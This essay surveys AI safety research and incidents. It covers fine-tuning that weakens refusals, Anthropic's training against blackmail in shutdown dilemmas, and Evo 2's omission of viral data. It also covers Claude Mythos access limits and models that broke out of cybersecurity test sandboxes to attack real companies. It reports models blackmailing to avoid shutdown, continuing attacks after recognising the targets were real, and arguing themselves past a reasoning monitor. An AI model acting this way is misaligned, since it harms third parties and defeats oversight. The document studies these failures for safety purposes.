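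*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the effects of fine-tuning on many kinds of harmless data. General collections of instructions and helpful answers often weakened refusals, and the three with the largest effect typically raised compliance with harmful requests by 15 to 22 percentage points. Data for a single well-defined task usually changed compliance by only a few points. A plausible reason is that general instruction data shows an assistant always doing what people ask.

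However, one model lost much of its tendency to refuse after training on school mathematics. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning on medical exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 33% to 38% of the harmful requests in three safety tests.

Training the same model on the same data from a different random starting point also changed compliance, by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. As the first paper's title indicates, a simple classifier could still tell from the model's internal activity which requests were harmful. The model had kept the distinction but no longer acted on it, which suggests that developers may be able to restore refusals without reteaching it what is harmful.

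### Whether good conduct generalises

If fine-tuning on a few thousand bad answers can worsen a model's general behaviour, a few thousand good ones might improve it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

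| Additional training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with explanations | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Showing the model the right action helped surprisingly little, even in situations very like the test. Explaining the reasons helped much more. The advice data was the most efficient, although in those examples the AI only advised a person who faced the dilemma. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

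Another experiment resembles emergent misalignment in reverse. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, none of them specifically about blackmail, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They suspect Claude had treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in science fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

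Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) judged in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues reported the best of many attempts, on a few kinds of dilemma, and explicitly did not claim to have solved the problem.

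Bad conduct may seem to spread more easily than good partly because researchers judge the two by different standards. They say that bad conduct has generalised when a model gives harmful answers to 20% of unrelated questions, but a model that behaved well in 80% of unfamiliar situations would count as a failure. Good conduct has to hold in almost every situation, and a few thousand examples are unlikely to achieve that.

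### What to test before release

A company that tunes a model for accountancy also needs to test it outside accountancy, by asking the original and tuned models the same harmless questions and comparing their answers. This takes many answers, because rare misbehaviour is easy to miss. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, there is a 60% chance that a sample of 50 will contain no harmful answers (0.99<sup>50</sup>), and it takes 300 answers to bring that chance down to about 5%.

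Test prompts should look like those in the finished product. Carrasco-Farré points out that misalignment appears more easily when a prompt resembles the training data, and that many products wrap a user's question in a fixed template. If the product gives the model a new name or access to software, the tests should too. Claude 4's safety training relied mainly on conversations, and Kutasov and colleagues blame this for much of the model's misbehaviour when it had tools.

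Developers should separately test how the model responds to harmful requests, both within the profession and outside it. They should run this test on the exact model they intend to release, because a second training run on the same data can produce different behaviour. Asking the model whether it is aligned cannot replace the test, because some harmful models answer yes. Reading the model's written reasoning is useful but increasingly unreliable because, as Lindsey notes, newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.

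Developers should also check the training data for wrong answers, especially subtle ones. Those with access to the model's internal activity can look for warning signs there too. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, before the model had given any harmful answers in tests. Shone and Dunlap found that comparing individual neurons before and after fine-tuning helps an auditor find hidden behaviours (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). A company that fine-tunes a closed model through its provider's service usually can't inspect the model's internal activity, and would have to rely on the provider to do it.

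Public tests exist for many of these problems. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, trained models to do better on benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including deception and violations of privacy, without reducing their capabilities. A developer who finds a fault could use similar methods to fix it. But once a model has trained on a test, or on very similar material, a good score is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, so the developer should reserve some tests solely for the final decision.

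## Evo 2 and Claude Mythos: withholding data and withholding access

Fine-tuning can make a model harmful by accident, but some specialist abilities are dangerous even when training goes as planned. A model skilled in virology could help design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus, and a model that finds software flaws could help repair or exploit them. Policymakers call such abilities dual-use.

A developer can prevent a model from learning a dangerous speciality, or restrict who can use the model. Evo 2's developers left one large group of viruses out of the DNA model's training data, then published everything. Anthropic's general model, Claude Mythos Preview, turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking, so the company offered it only to selected cybersecurity defenders.

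### What Evo 2 does

Evo 2 works much like a language model, but it is trained on DNA, which has a four-letter alphabet. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it to predict the next letter in 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. The larger of its two versions has 40 billion parameters and can process a million letters at once.

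Predicting letters is useful because evolution tends to remove harmful mutations. The sequences that survive follow patterns, and a mutation that breaks a pattern makes a sequence less probable. A researcher can therefore score a mutation as

ln *p*<sub>mutated</sub> − ln *p*<sub>original</sub>

where each *p* is the probability Evo 2 gives to that version of the sequence. If the mutated version is a hundredth as probable as the original, the score is −4.6, which suggests that the mutation does damage. Evo 2 had no training on known disease mutations, but it set a new standard at predicting which mutations outside the protein-coding parts of the genome cause disease.

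Evo 2 can also write DNA. Given the start of the genome of a very simple bacterium, it produced sequences about as long as the whole genome. Nearly 70% of the genes in them resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for its predecessor. Brixi and colleagues checked the genes with software, so they look natural but may not be able to sustain a cell.

### The missing viruses

Anyone can download Evo 2 and change it, so a filter on users' requests would have been easy to remove. After consulting biosecurity experts, the developers instead trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals, plants and fungi. The developers reasoned that a model not trained on human viruses would not learn to design them.

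Brixi and colleagues measured the effect in three ways. The first was perplexity, e<sup>*L*</sup>, where *L* is the average penalty −ln *p* per letter. Perplexity is 1 for a model that always predicts correctly and 4 for one that gives each of the four letters an equal chance. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the omitted viruses, so it predicted their genomes badly. Second, they compared Evo 2's scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses with laboratory measurements of the mutations' effects. They found no correlation, although the same method worked for bacterial and human proteins. Finally, when they tried to make it write proteins from human viruses, its output was essentially random.

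These results are good evidence about the model as released. They also fit the results for ESM3, a protein model that became noticeably worse on tests about viruses when its developers left out viral proteins. Brixi and colleagues warned that later training might get around the omission of data from Evo 2, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training can restore some of the missing ability.

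### Graded access to biological data

Leaving data out of one model achieves little if another developer can download the same data and train on it. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose controlling the data itself, with five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 is roughly the data left out of Evo 2's training. The higher levels cover data that connects a virus's genes to its behaviour, and Level 4, the highest, covers data on changes that would make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form. About 1% of biological data would face new restrictions, according to an estimate in *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with one of the proposal's authors.

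For sensitive data, they favour trusted research environments. A scientist sends a program to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results come out. Researchers in England already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. Training an AI model this way is harder, because releasing the finished model can also release much of what it learned from the data. The environment would have to retain the parameters of any model trained on the most hazardous data, and the existing examples don't include large-scale training runs.

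Other proposals from 2026 complement this one. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, would grade the tools by risk and verify the people who use them. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) argues that American biological data sits in separate, incompatible collections, and he proposes managed access partly to make the data more useful. Scientists might resent the controls less if they got cleaner and more compatible data in return for proving who they are.

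The most concrete objection is that data access controls could slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who otherwise admires the scheme, uses the example of early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but to avoid delaying this work, an expert panel would have had to lift them before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

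The objection is strongest for the laboratory studies that followed. The genome alone would probably have fallen under Level 1, the lightest restriction, while studies of how the virus enters human cells would have ranked much higher. An exception that applied automatically when doctors reported a new disease would avoid the wait for a committee, but it would also open the data when, as the post points out, the case for restricting it is strongest.

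It is also uncertain which data matters. The levels are based on the assumption that a model needs laboratory data about what viruses do before it can predict anything dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses thrive, and that the levels would need revision if this approach generalised. Controls would then have to cover far more than 1% of the data or lose much of their effect. Jaime Yassif of NTI also considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogens would be enough.

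### A general model that can hack

Leaving out data works best when a dangerous ability depends on an identifiable body of data. Hacking does not seem to depend on one. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it called the model's cybersecurity strength "a direct result" of its broader capability, explaining that a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its flaws. According to VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos*, the company's technical report added that it had not trained the model specifically for security work, and described the hacking ability as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

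In a trial on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), compared with two from Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier.

The explanation is plausible, because building an exploit, like difficult debugging, involves reading unfamiliar code, forming a theory about it, testing the theory and trying again. But the only evidence for it is Anthropic's description of its own training. The public web also contains much writing about security, so a model can learn about hacking without its developer intending to teach it. Measuring how much that material contributes would require training a second model without it, which would be extremely expensive. Even then, a developer who wanted a model that programs very well would still have to train it on programming.

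Anthropic instead restricted access to Claude Mythos. It reported that within a few weeks it had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in every major operating system and web browser. It then launched Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use the model to secure their software, and committed $100 million in credits to pay for that use.

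### How large the jump was

Some sceptics thought that Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) collected the public evidence and distinguished between two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and then building something that exploits it.

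To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). The two had looked equal because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview and because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports a marked improvement in attacks with many steps. On one of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done.

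The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching than before, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

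Mythos Preview did least well on curl, heavily audited software for transferring data whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. This suggests that those tools were already very good, but code searched so often may have few flaws left, so the test can't show how the model compares on neglected software.

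Epoch AI thinks the practical gain lies in sorting real flaws from false ones. A model that can build a working exploit can prove that a suspected flaw is real, which saves engineers a lot of checking. If so, removing the skill that made Mythos Preview dangerous would also have made it less useful to defenders.

### Fable 5 and the weaker model

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Classifiers, programs that sort requests into kinds, looked for signs of hacking.

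When a classifier wrongly flags an honest request, sending it to a weaker model does less harm than refusing it. Most flagged requests can be honest if attackers are rare. If one in 1,000 security questions comes from an attacker, and a classifier catches 99% of those but also flags 2% of the honest ones, about 95% of the flagged questions come from honest users. Most of these users could probably still get a usable answer from the weaker model. Attackers would get the same answer, so the arrangement is only as safe as the weaker model.

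### Tests that reached real systems

Restrictions on customers don't apply to a developer's own tests. To measure what a model can do, testers usually switch off the classifiers and rely on a sealed environment to contain it. Several of these environments failed in the summer of 2026.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through an unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents, and in September the company added a fourth, from January. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

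All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by one outside partner, Irregular. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. It was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and the instructions did not limit where it could look.

| Model | What it did | When there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
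| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort the task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | Concluded that it was in a simulation and continued |
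| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic first judged that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning failures in what the models were disposed to do. The models had been told that everything was simulated, and the newest one stopped when it detected that this was false. Most of the break-ins exploited basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, so they did not require the exceptional skill that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

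In September Anthropic changed its explanation. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, in which it continues a task despite the risk of harm. Mythos 5 was the worst case. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then took the year on the computers' clocks, 2026, as proof that the setting was staged.

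Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 was mistaken by restarting the run from various points with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the history of the task, were much more likely to judge that the internet was real. A mistake would not explain this difference well, since the copies saw the same evidence and differed only in their involvement in the task.

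The reruns also weakened the encouraging part of the July account, which was that the internal model had decided to stop its attack. When Anthropic restarted the run, the model continued the attack in most cases, so its original decision may have been lucky. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave on the real internet.

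Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had concluded that nothing was real and the monitor accepted its argument. Anthropic has asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. This is important because Anthropic has now given two different explanations of its own models' conduct.

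A sealed environment also can't be the whole answer. In August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, and the testers had given it internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A model that could not hack would have been harmless in all these tests, however badly they were configured, but Anthropic could not have built one without giving up much of the model's programming skill.

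### The cost to legitimate users

Omitting viruses that infect eukaryotes from Evo 2's training data hurts virologists most, because nobody can apply for access to the missing ability. Plants are eukaryotes, so a scientist studying a viral disease of wheat also gets a worse model. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which presents a language model for viruses called LucaVirus, notes that technical and biosafety problems had held back the use of such models in virology. Everyone else can use all of Evo 2 for free without proving who they are.

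Anthropic gave only approved defenders access to Mythos Preview, with its full hacking ability, so nobody else could use the model even for unrelated work such as accounting or chemistry. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies, although a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may need help more. Anthropic later admitted more organisations to the project, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* set out a plan to let many others use models of this class for specific defensive tasks. Fable 5 later gave ordinary users most of Mythos Preview's abilities.

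### How long the protection lasts

A developer can't take back a model's parameters after publishing them. Evo 2's safeguard still works to some extent after publication, because the parameters don't contain the missing knowledge. How well it works depends on how easily people can get the missing data. This is why Bloomfield and colleagues think that controls on the most sensitive data would make it safer to publish biological models openly.

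Anthropic's safeguards depend on keeping the model's parameters secret. The list of approved users and the classifiers are outside the model, so anyone who stole the parameters could run it without either. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests would remain, but even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it.

Both safeguards were voluntary, and another company could have decided differently. Outsiders can check what Evo 2's developers did because the training data is public. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't be sure what a model can do when its training data is proprietary or state-controlled. For Mythos, Anthropic decides who counts as a defender and what the classifiers block. The public has to take much of this on trust, as it does with the cryptographic findings the company withheld in December. AISI and METR can examine the models, but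 they don't decide who gets access. Graded access to data would move at least some of these decisions to governments and research funders.

Neither safeguard stops a competitor from developing similar capabilities. Anthropic expected that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was about four months behind Mythos Preview relative to the trend. A short delay can still have lasting value in software, because a repaired flaw stays repaired on every computer that installs the update. Project Glasswing's success therefore depends more on how many flaws its members fixed than on how long they had exclusive access to the model.

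A delay helps less in biology, where protecting people against a new virus can take months or years. Leaving viruses out of Evo 2's training data also doesn't stop other developers from including them, as LucaVirus's developers did. Nobody can recall data that is already on the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out, so Bloomfield and colleagues focus on new data that scientists have not yet made generally available. Their plan will work only if dangerous future models need that new data and can't learn enough from the genomes already online.

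## Proposals to keep superhuman ability narrow

Evo 2's developers withheld data from one model, and Anthropic withheld access to another. Several researchers, and Microsoft, have proposed a broader policy of building systems that exceed humans in chosen domains, such as reading medical scans. Developers would avoid building any system that exceeds humans at everything, at least until someone knew how to control it.

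### The proposals

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler (2019) describes companies' AI research as producing systems that provide services, such as translating a text. As AI takes over more of that research, services could come to cover almost every task, including developing new services. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. Together they could do whatever people had expected of a superintelligent machine, but they would be a collection of products rather than one agent pursuing its own goal.

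The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to impose a limit. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes AGI as the combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (a broad range of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them), all at or above the highest human level. Researchers and officials from 13 countries, who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, used the same scheme and considered systems with all three properties the hardest to control. The table combines their examples with Aguirre's.

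| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Robotic lawnmower | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| Personal assistant of modest ability | High | High | Low |
| Self-driving car better than any human driver | High | Low | High |
| Powerful system that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| AGI | High | High | High |

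Aguirre would stop developers from building the systems in the last row and encourage "Tool AI" in the others. He compares tools, which can still be dangerous, to a chainsaw, and the last-row systems to a pet tiger.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) would mainly give up AI autonomy. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities but has no goals. They also think narrow agents might be safe to operate if developers train them on limited data, restrict their actions to one domain, and have a Scientist AI check the agents' proposed actions.

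Microsoft's version is a company strategy. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), promises systems that are mostly domain-specific and have limited autonomy, which he expects to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Charts Ambitious AI Vision Beyond OpenAI*, the work was to start with medical diagnosis, and Suleyman thought medical superintelligence might be two to three years away.

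Zhang and colleagues, who defined the specialised generalist in a 2024 paper, write that such systems are easier to control than generalists because they have clearer boundaries. They do not test this claim.

These texts differ in what they would restrict, but the case for narrow superhuman ability rests on four premises:

1. A system can escape human control only if it combines skill with breadth and autonomy.
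2. Developers can keep superhuman ability inside a chosen domain.
3. Systems limited in this way would deliver most of the benefits of AI.
4. Governments, or the companies themselves, can make developers respect the limit.

### Whether losing control takes all three properties

Bengio and colleagues give the most careful argument for the first premise. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the actions open to a system. A chess program has skill and a goal, but it can only move pieces. A system that only estimates probabilities may have a great deal of knowledge but no goal. They conclude that removing any one of the three would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

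However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people can misuse systems with little autonomy to do severe harm. A program that only answers questions about viruses could help someone make a dangerous one. The advocates accept this. Aguirre would apply stricter rules to an expert virology system "even if narrow and passive", and Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could use a Scientist AI to design biological weapons. The premise is therefore plausible for loss of control but not for harm in general. A policy based on it also needs rules for particular subjects, such as the proposed controls on biological data.

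Autonomy is also easy to add. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do next to achieve a goal, and have ordinary software carry out each answer. They would use a second copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, but this works only while the developer controls how people use the system. Narrowness is harder to undo, because no such loop would enable AlphaFold to write a persuasive email. This is a reason to restrict breadth as well as autonomy.

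Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that AI need not surpass people in every field to be hard to control. They say a limited system can cause trouble if many institutions use it or if it makes important decisions. The break-ins during the 2026 security tests partly support this argument, since most exploited weak passwords and similar faults. But the affected companies could repair the damage. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish severe failures from permanent ones. A severe failure becomes permanent only if people also fail to stop the harm from spreading and then fail to recover. Exceptional skill across many fields may matter most at those later stages.

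### Keeping ability inside a domain

AlphaFold shows that superhuman ability can be narrow. The question is how many valuable abilities are like this.

Some skills are hard to separate from broader knowledge and ability. Aguirre notes that fairly small AI systems can drive reasonably well, but the reliability people demand takes extensive knowledge of the world. A driver needs to know, for instance, that a child may follow a ball into the road. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements in programming and reasoning. Even in biology, where narrow models do well, the broadly trained Intern-S1-Pro beat a small specialist model on most of the specialist's own tasks. Developers who want the best performance in a field therefore often have a reason to train on much more than that field.

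Drexler replies that limiting a system's task doesn't require limiting its knowledge. A translation service needs knowledge of law, cookery and football to translate texts about them well, but its task is still only to translate. It is limited by the inputs it receives, the outputs it may produce and the resources it has.

This is a sensible way to design software, but it narrows how a model is used rather than what it can do. If the translator is a large language model, the same model may also be able to plan a fraud, and only the surrounding software prevents users from asking it to. Microsoft's medical work relies on this kind of limit. Suleyman's main example of domain-specific superintelligence is MAI-DxO, whose best results came from OpenAI's general model o3. A hospital would use MAI-DxO only for diagnosis, but the model inside it can also write code and discuss tax law.

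Developers can try to remove unwanted abilities from a general model. The Singapore participants considered filtering the training data the most durable method. In one experiment they cite, a model trained without text about biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as models treated after training. "Unlearning", which suppresses an ability in a finished model, takes less compute but is weaker. Even versions designed to resist tampering withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Both methods remove only a few chosen subjects, so the model remains far broader than one that knows a single subject.

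A system that keeps learning would also probably outgrow its domain. Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialists too, but because specialists perform well. The Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence they propose would acquire new skills as fast as possible. Zhang and colleagues likewise want specialised generalists to keep learning new tasks indefinitely and to find those tasks for themselves.

### Narrow systems that add up to a broad one

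A company can connect a system that plans, one that writes code and one that negotiates. The combination may be general even though no single system is. Drexler (2019) intends this in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides in which a comprehensive range of services fills the role of general ability. If the collection lacks a skill, another service can develop a system that has it, so the narrowness of each part does not set a fixed limit on what the collection can do.

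Aguirre also favours combining narrow parts, on the grounds that people can monitor the connections between them. A single large network turns a request into an action through billions of calculations that nobody can follow. If a planning system has to send a written proposal to a separate purchasing system, a person can read the proposal and refuse it or limit the budget. The combined system may still have all three of Aguirre's properties, but someone can stop it at the connections between its parts.

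How much safety this adds depends on whether people use those places. Reading every message is slow, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to automate the approvals. Aguirre acknowledges that AI systems could communicate more efficiently in forms that people can't understand, but wants human understanding to take priority. That would require a rule, since the faster system would otherwise have the advantage.

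The parts might also collude, cooperating against the people in charge. Bengio and colleagues warn of this even for narrow agents, while Drexler thinks that collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt. Much depends on how different the systems are. Suppose that five systems check every proposal, and that each misses a harmful one 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it in 0.2<sup>5</sup> of cases, or about 0.03%. If all five are versions of the same model and share its blind spots, the figure could be as high as 20%. Bengio and colleagues mention making narrow systems by distilling them from one generalist, which would make the checkers more likely to share blind spots.

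Systems can also fail together without colluding. The Singapore participants give the example of a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers but not among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. Testing each system alone would not reveal the problem. They add that such failures are hard to reproduce in a lab, so there is little evidence yet on whether a large collection of narrow systems would be safer than one general system.

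### How much people would give up

Aguirre claims that Tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AGI. He argues that nuclear physics already has physicists, so it needs better tools for them rather than an artificial physicist. He quotes the economist Michael Webb's opinion that GPT-4-generation models could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" without any larger models. Drexler argues more generally that AI systems are valuable for the services they perform, so an AGI agent would offer nothing compelling that a collection of services could not.

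Weather forecasting and protein prediction support this view, because narrow models have brought large gains in both. Medicine supports it less well than Suleyman suggests. He cites MAI-DxO's lead over doctors on difficult cases, but this is weak evidence for what a narrow model could do, because the doctors worked at a disadvantage and most of the system's accuracy came from a general model.

Office work is harder to divide into narrow services. A chain of specialists might manage a DAYJOB task, but each handover is another chance to lose a detail such as the currency unit in the Caldervane reports. Suleyman's own list of applications starts with a very general product, an AI companion that would help everyone to learn, work and feel supported.

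Aguirre accepts that his policy would delay some cures and calls this "a real cost". His reply is that humanity can wait until AGI is safe and still enjoy its benefits, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. A simple calculation shows what this argument depends on. Suppose that AGI would bring equal benefits every year for the next *T* years, that a catastrophe would destroy all of them, and that waiting *d* years would remove the danger completely. Waiting then gives the higher expected benefit if the chance of catastrophe without the delay is greater than

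*d*/*T*

For a delay of 10 years out of 100, that chance must exceed 10%, but for the same delay out of 1,000 years it only has to exceed 1%. People who give great weight to future generations will therefore accept a long delay for a small reduction in risk. A patient who needs a cure within five years has a strong reason to disagree, and the calculation gives that patient's death no special weight. The calculation also assumes that the delay produces a solution, which nobody can guarantee.

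### Holding developers to the limit

Aguirre would start with computing power, because officials can measure it more easily than intelligence. Training a large model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and very few companies make them or the equipment to produce them. His plan would require developers to report training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and would prohibit runs above 10<sup>27</sup>, more than any model had used when he wrote. A second limit, of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, would restrict how fast a finished system could run. The chips could help enforce these limits, for example by stopping work unless a regulator regularly renewed their permission.

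He would add strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Their developers would pay for harm even if nobody could prove carelessness, as the owner of a wild animal does. Developers who showed that their system was weak, narrow or passive would face only ordinary liability, which requires the victim to prove fault. This would give companies a financial reason to prefer limited systems before legislators have agreed on detailed standards.

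Gains in efficiency are a serious problem for the cap. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, an ability that takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations today would take about 10<sup>25</sup> after five years, since 2.5<sup>5</sup> is about 98. That is the threshold for reporting, far below the cap. Aguirre acknowledges that the limits might have to fall over time or be replaced by rules based on what systems can do.

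A cap also limits a model's size, not its breadth. It favours narrow systems because some need very little computing (AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4), but a developer could use the whole allowance on a general model. Liability addresses breadth more directly, although courts would have to decide what counts as narrow. A company selling MAI-DxO, for example, could describe it as a diagnostic tool or as a general model in a medical product. Aguirre would require the developer to prove that the system qualifies as narrow, which is reasonable because the developer knows most about it.

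Voluntary restraint is weaker. Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025) reported that Microsoft said it would put human control ahead of maximum capability. But Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented the announcement as an attempt to catch up in the race to build AGI. Suleyman rejects the idea of such a race but concedes that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, and that companies and governments would have to coordinate to prevent this.

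Drexler is more optimistic about competition. He argues that it gives organisations little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, because they can use AI advice and still decide for themselves. That may be true of a government or a large company with experienced leaders, but it is less convincing for an investor who would happily let an unsupervised agent earn money by any legal means. AI services may give society as a whole everything it needs, but this investor wants an agent that finds its own opportunities. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies are already trying to build agents for almost every task people can do.

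International enforcement is harder still. Aguirre thinks that the United States and China must each first decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence, and that an agreement with inspections could follow. A treaty limiting chips would be easier to verify than one limiting breadth, because inspectors can count chips. But it would again restrict size, leaving national liability and licensing rules to keep powerful systems narrow.

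### Why a specialised generalist is a hard case

A specialised generalist matches the peak ability of a narrow system but handles a wider range of tasks. Aguirre includes a very similar system among his possible tools, suggesting that a developer could use half of a limited computing budget for general pretraining and the other half for training on a narrow range of tasks. This would give superhuman ability in those tasks and near-human ability elsewhere. He treats this as a compromise between narrow and general systems, but warns that pushing hard on any one of autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two.

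His three properties don't determine whether such a system is safe enough. It is highly general, but its intelligence is high in one domain and ordinary in the rest, so no single rating of its intelligence is accurate. If its developer also lets it act independently, it could fit the table's row for a modest personal assistant or its row for AGI.

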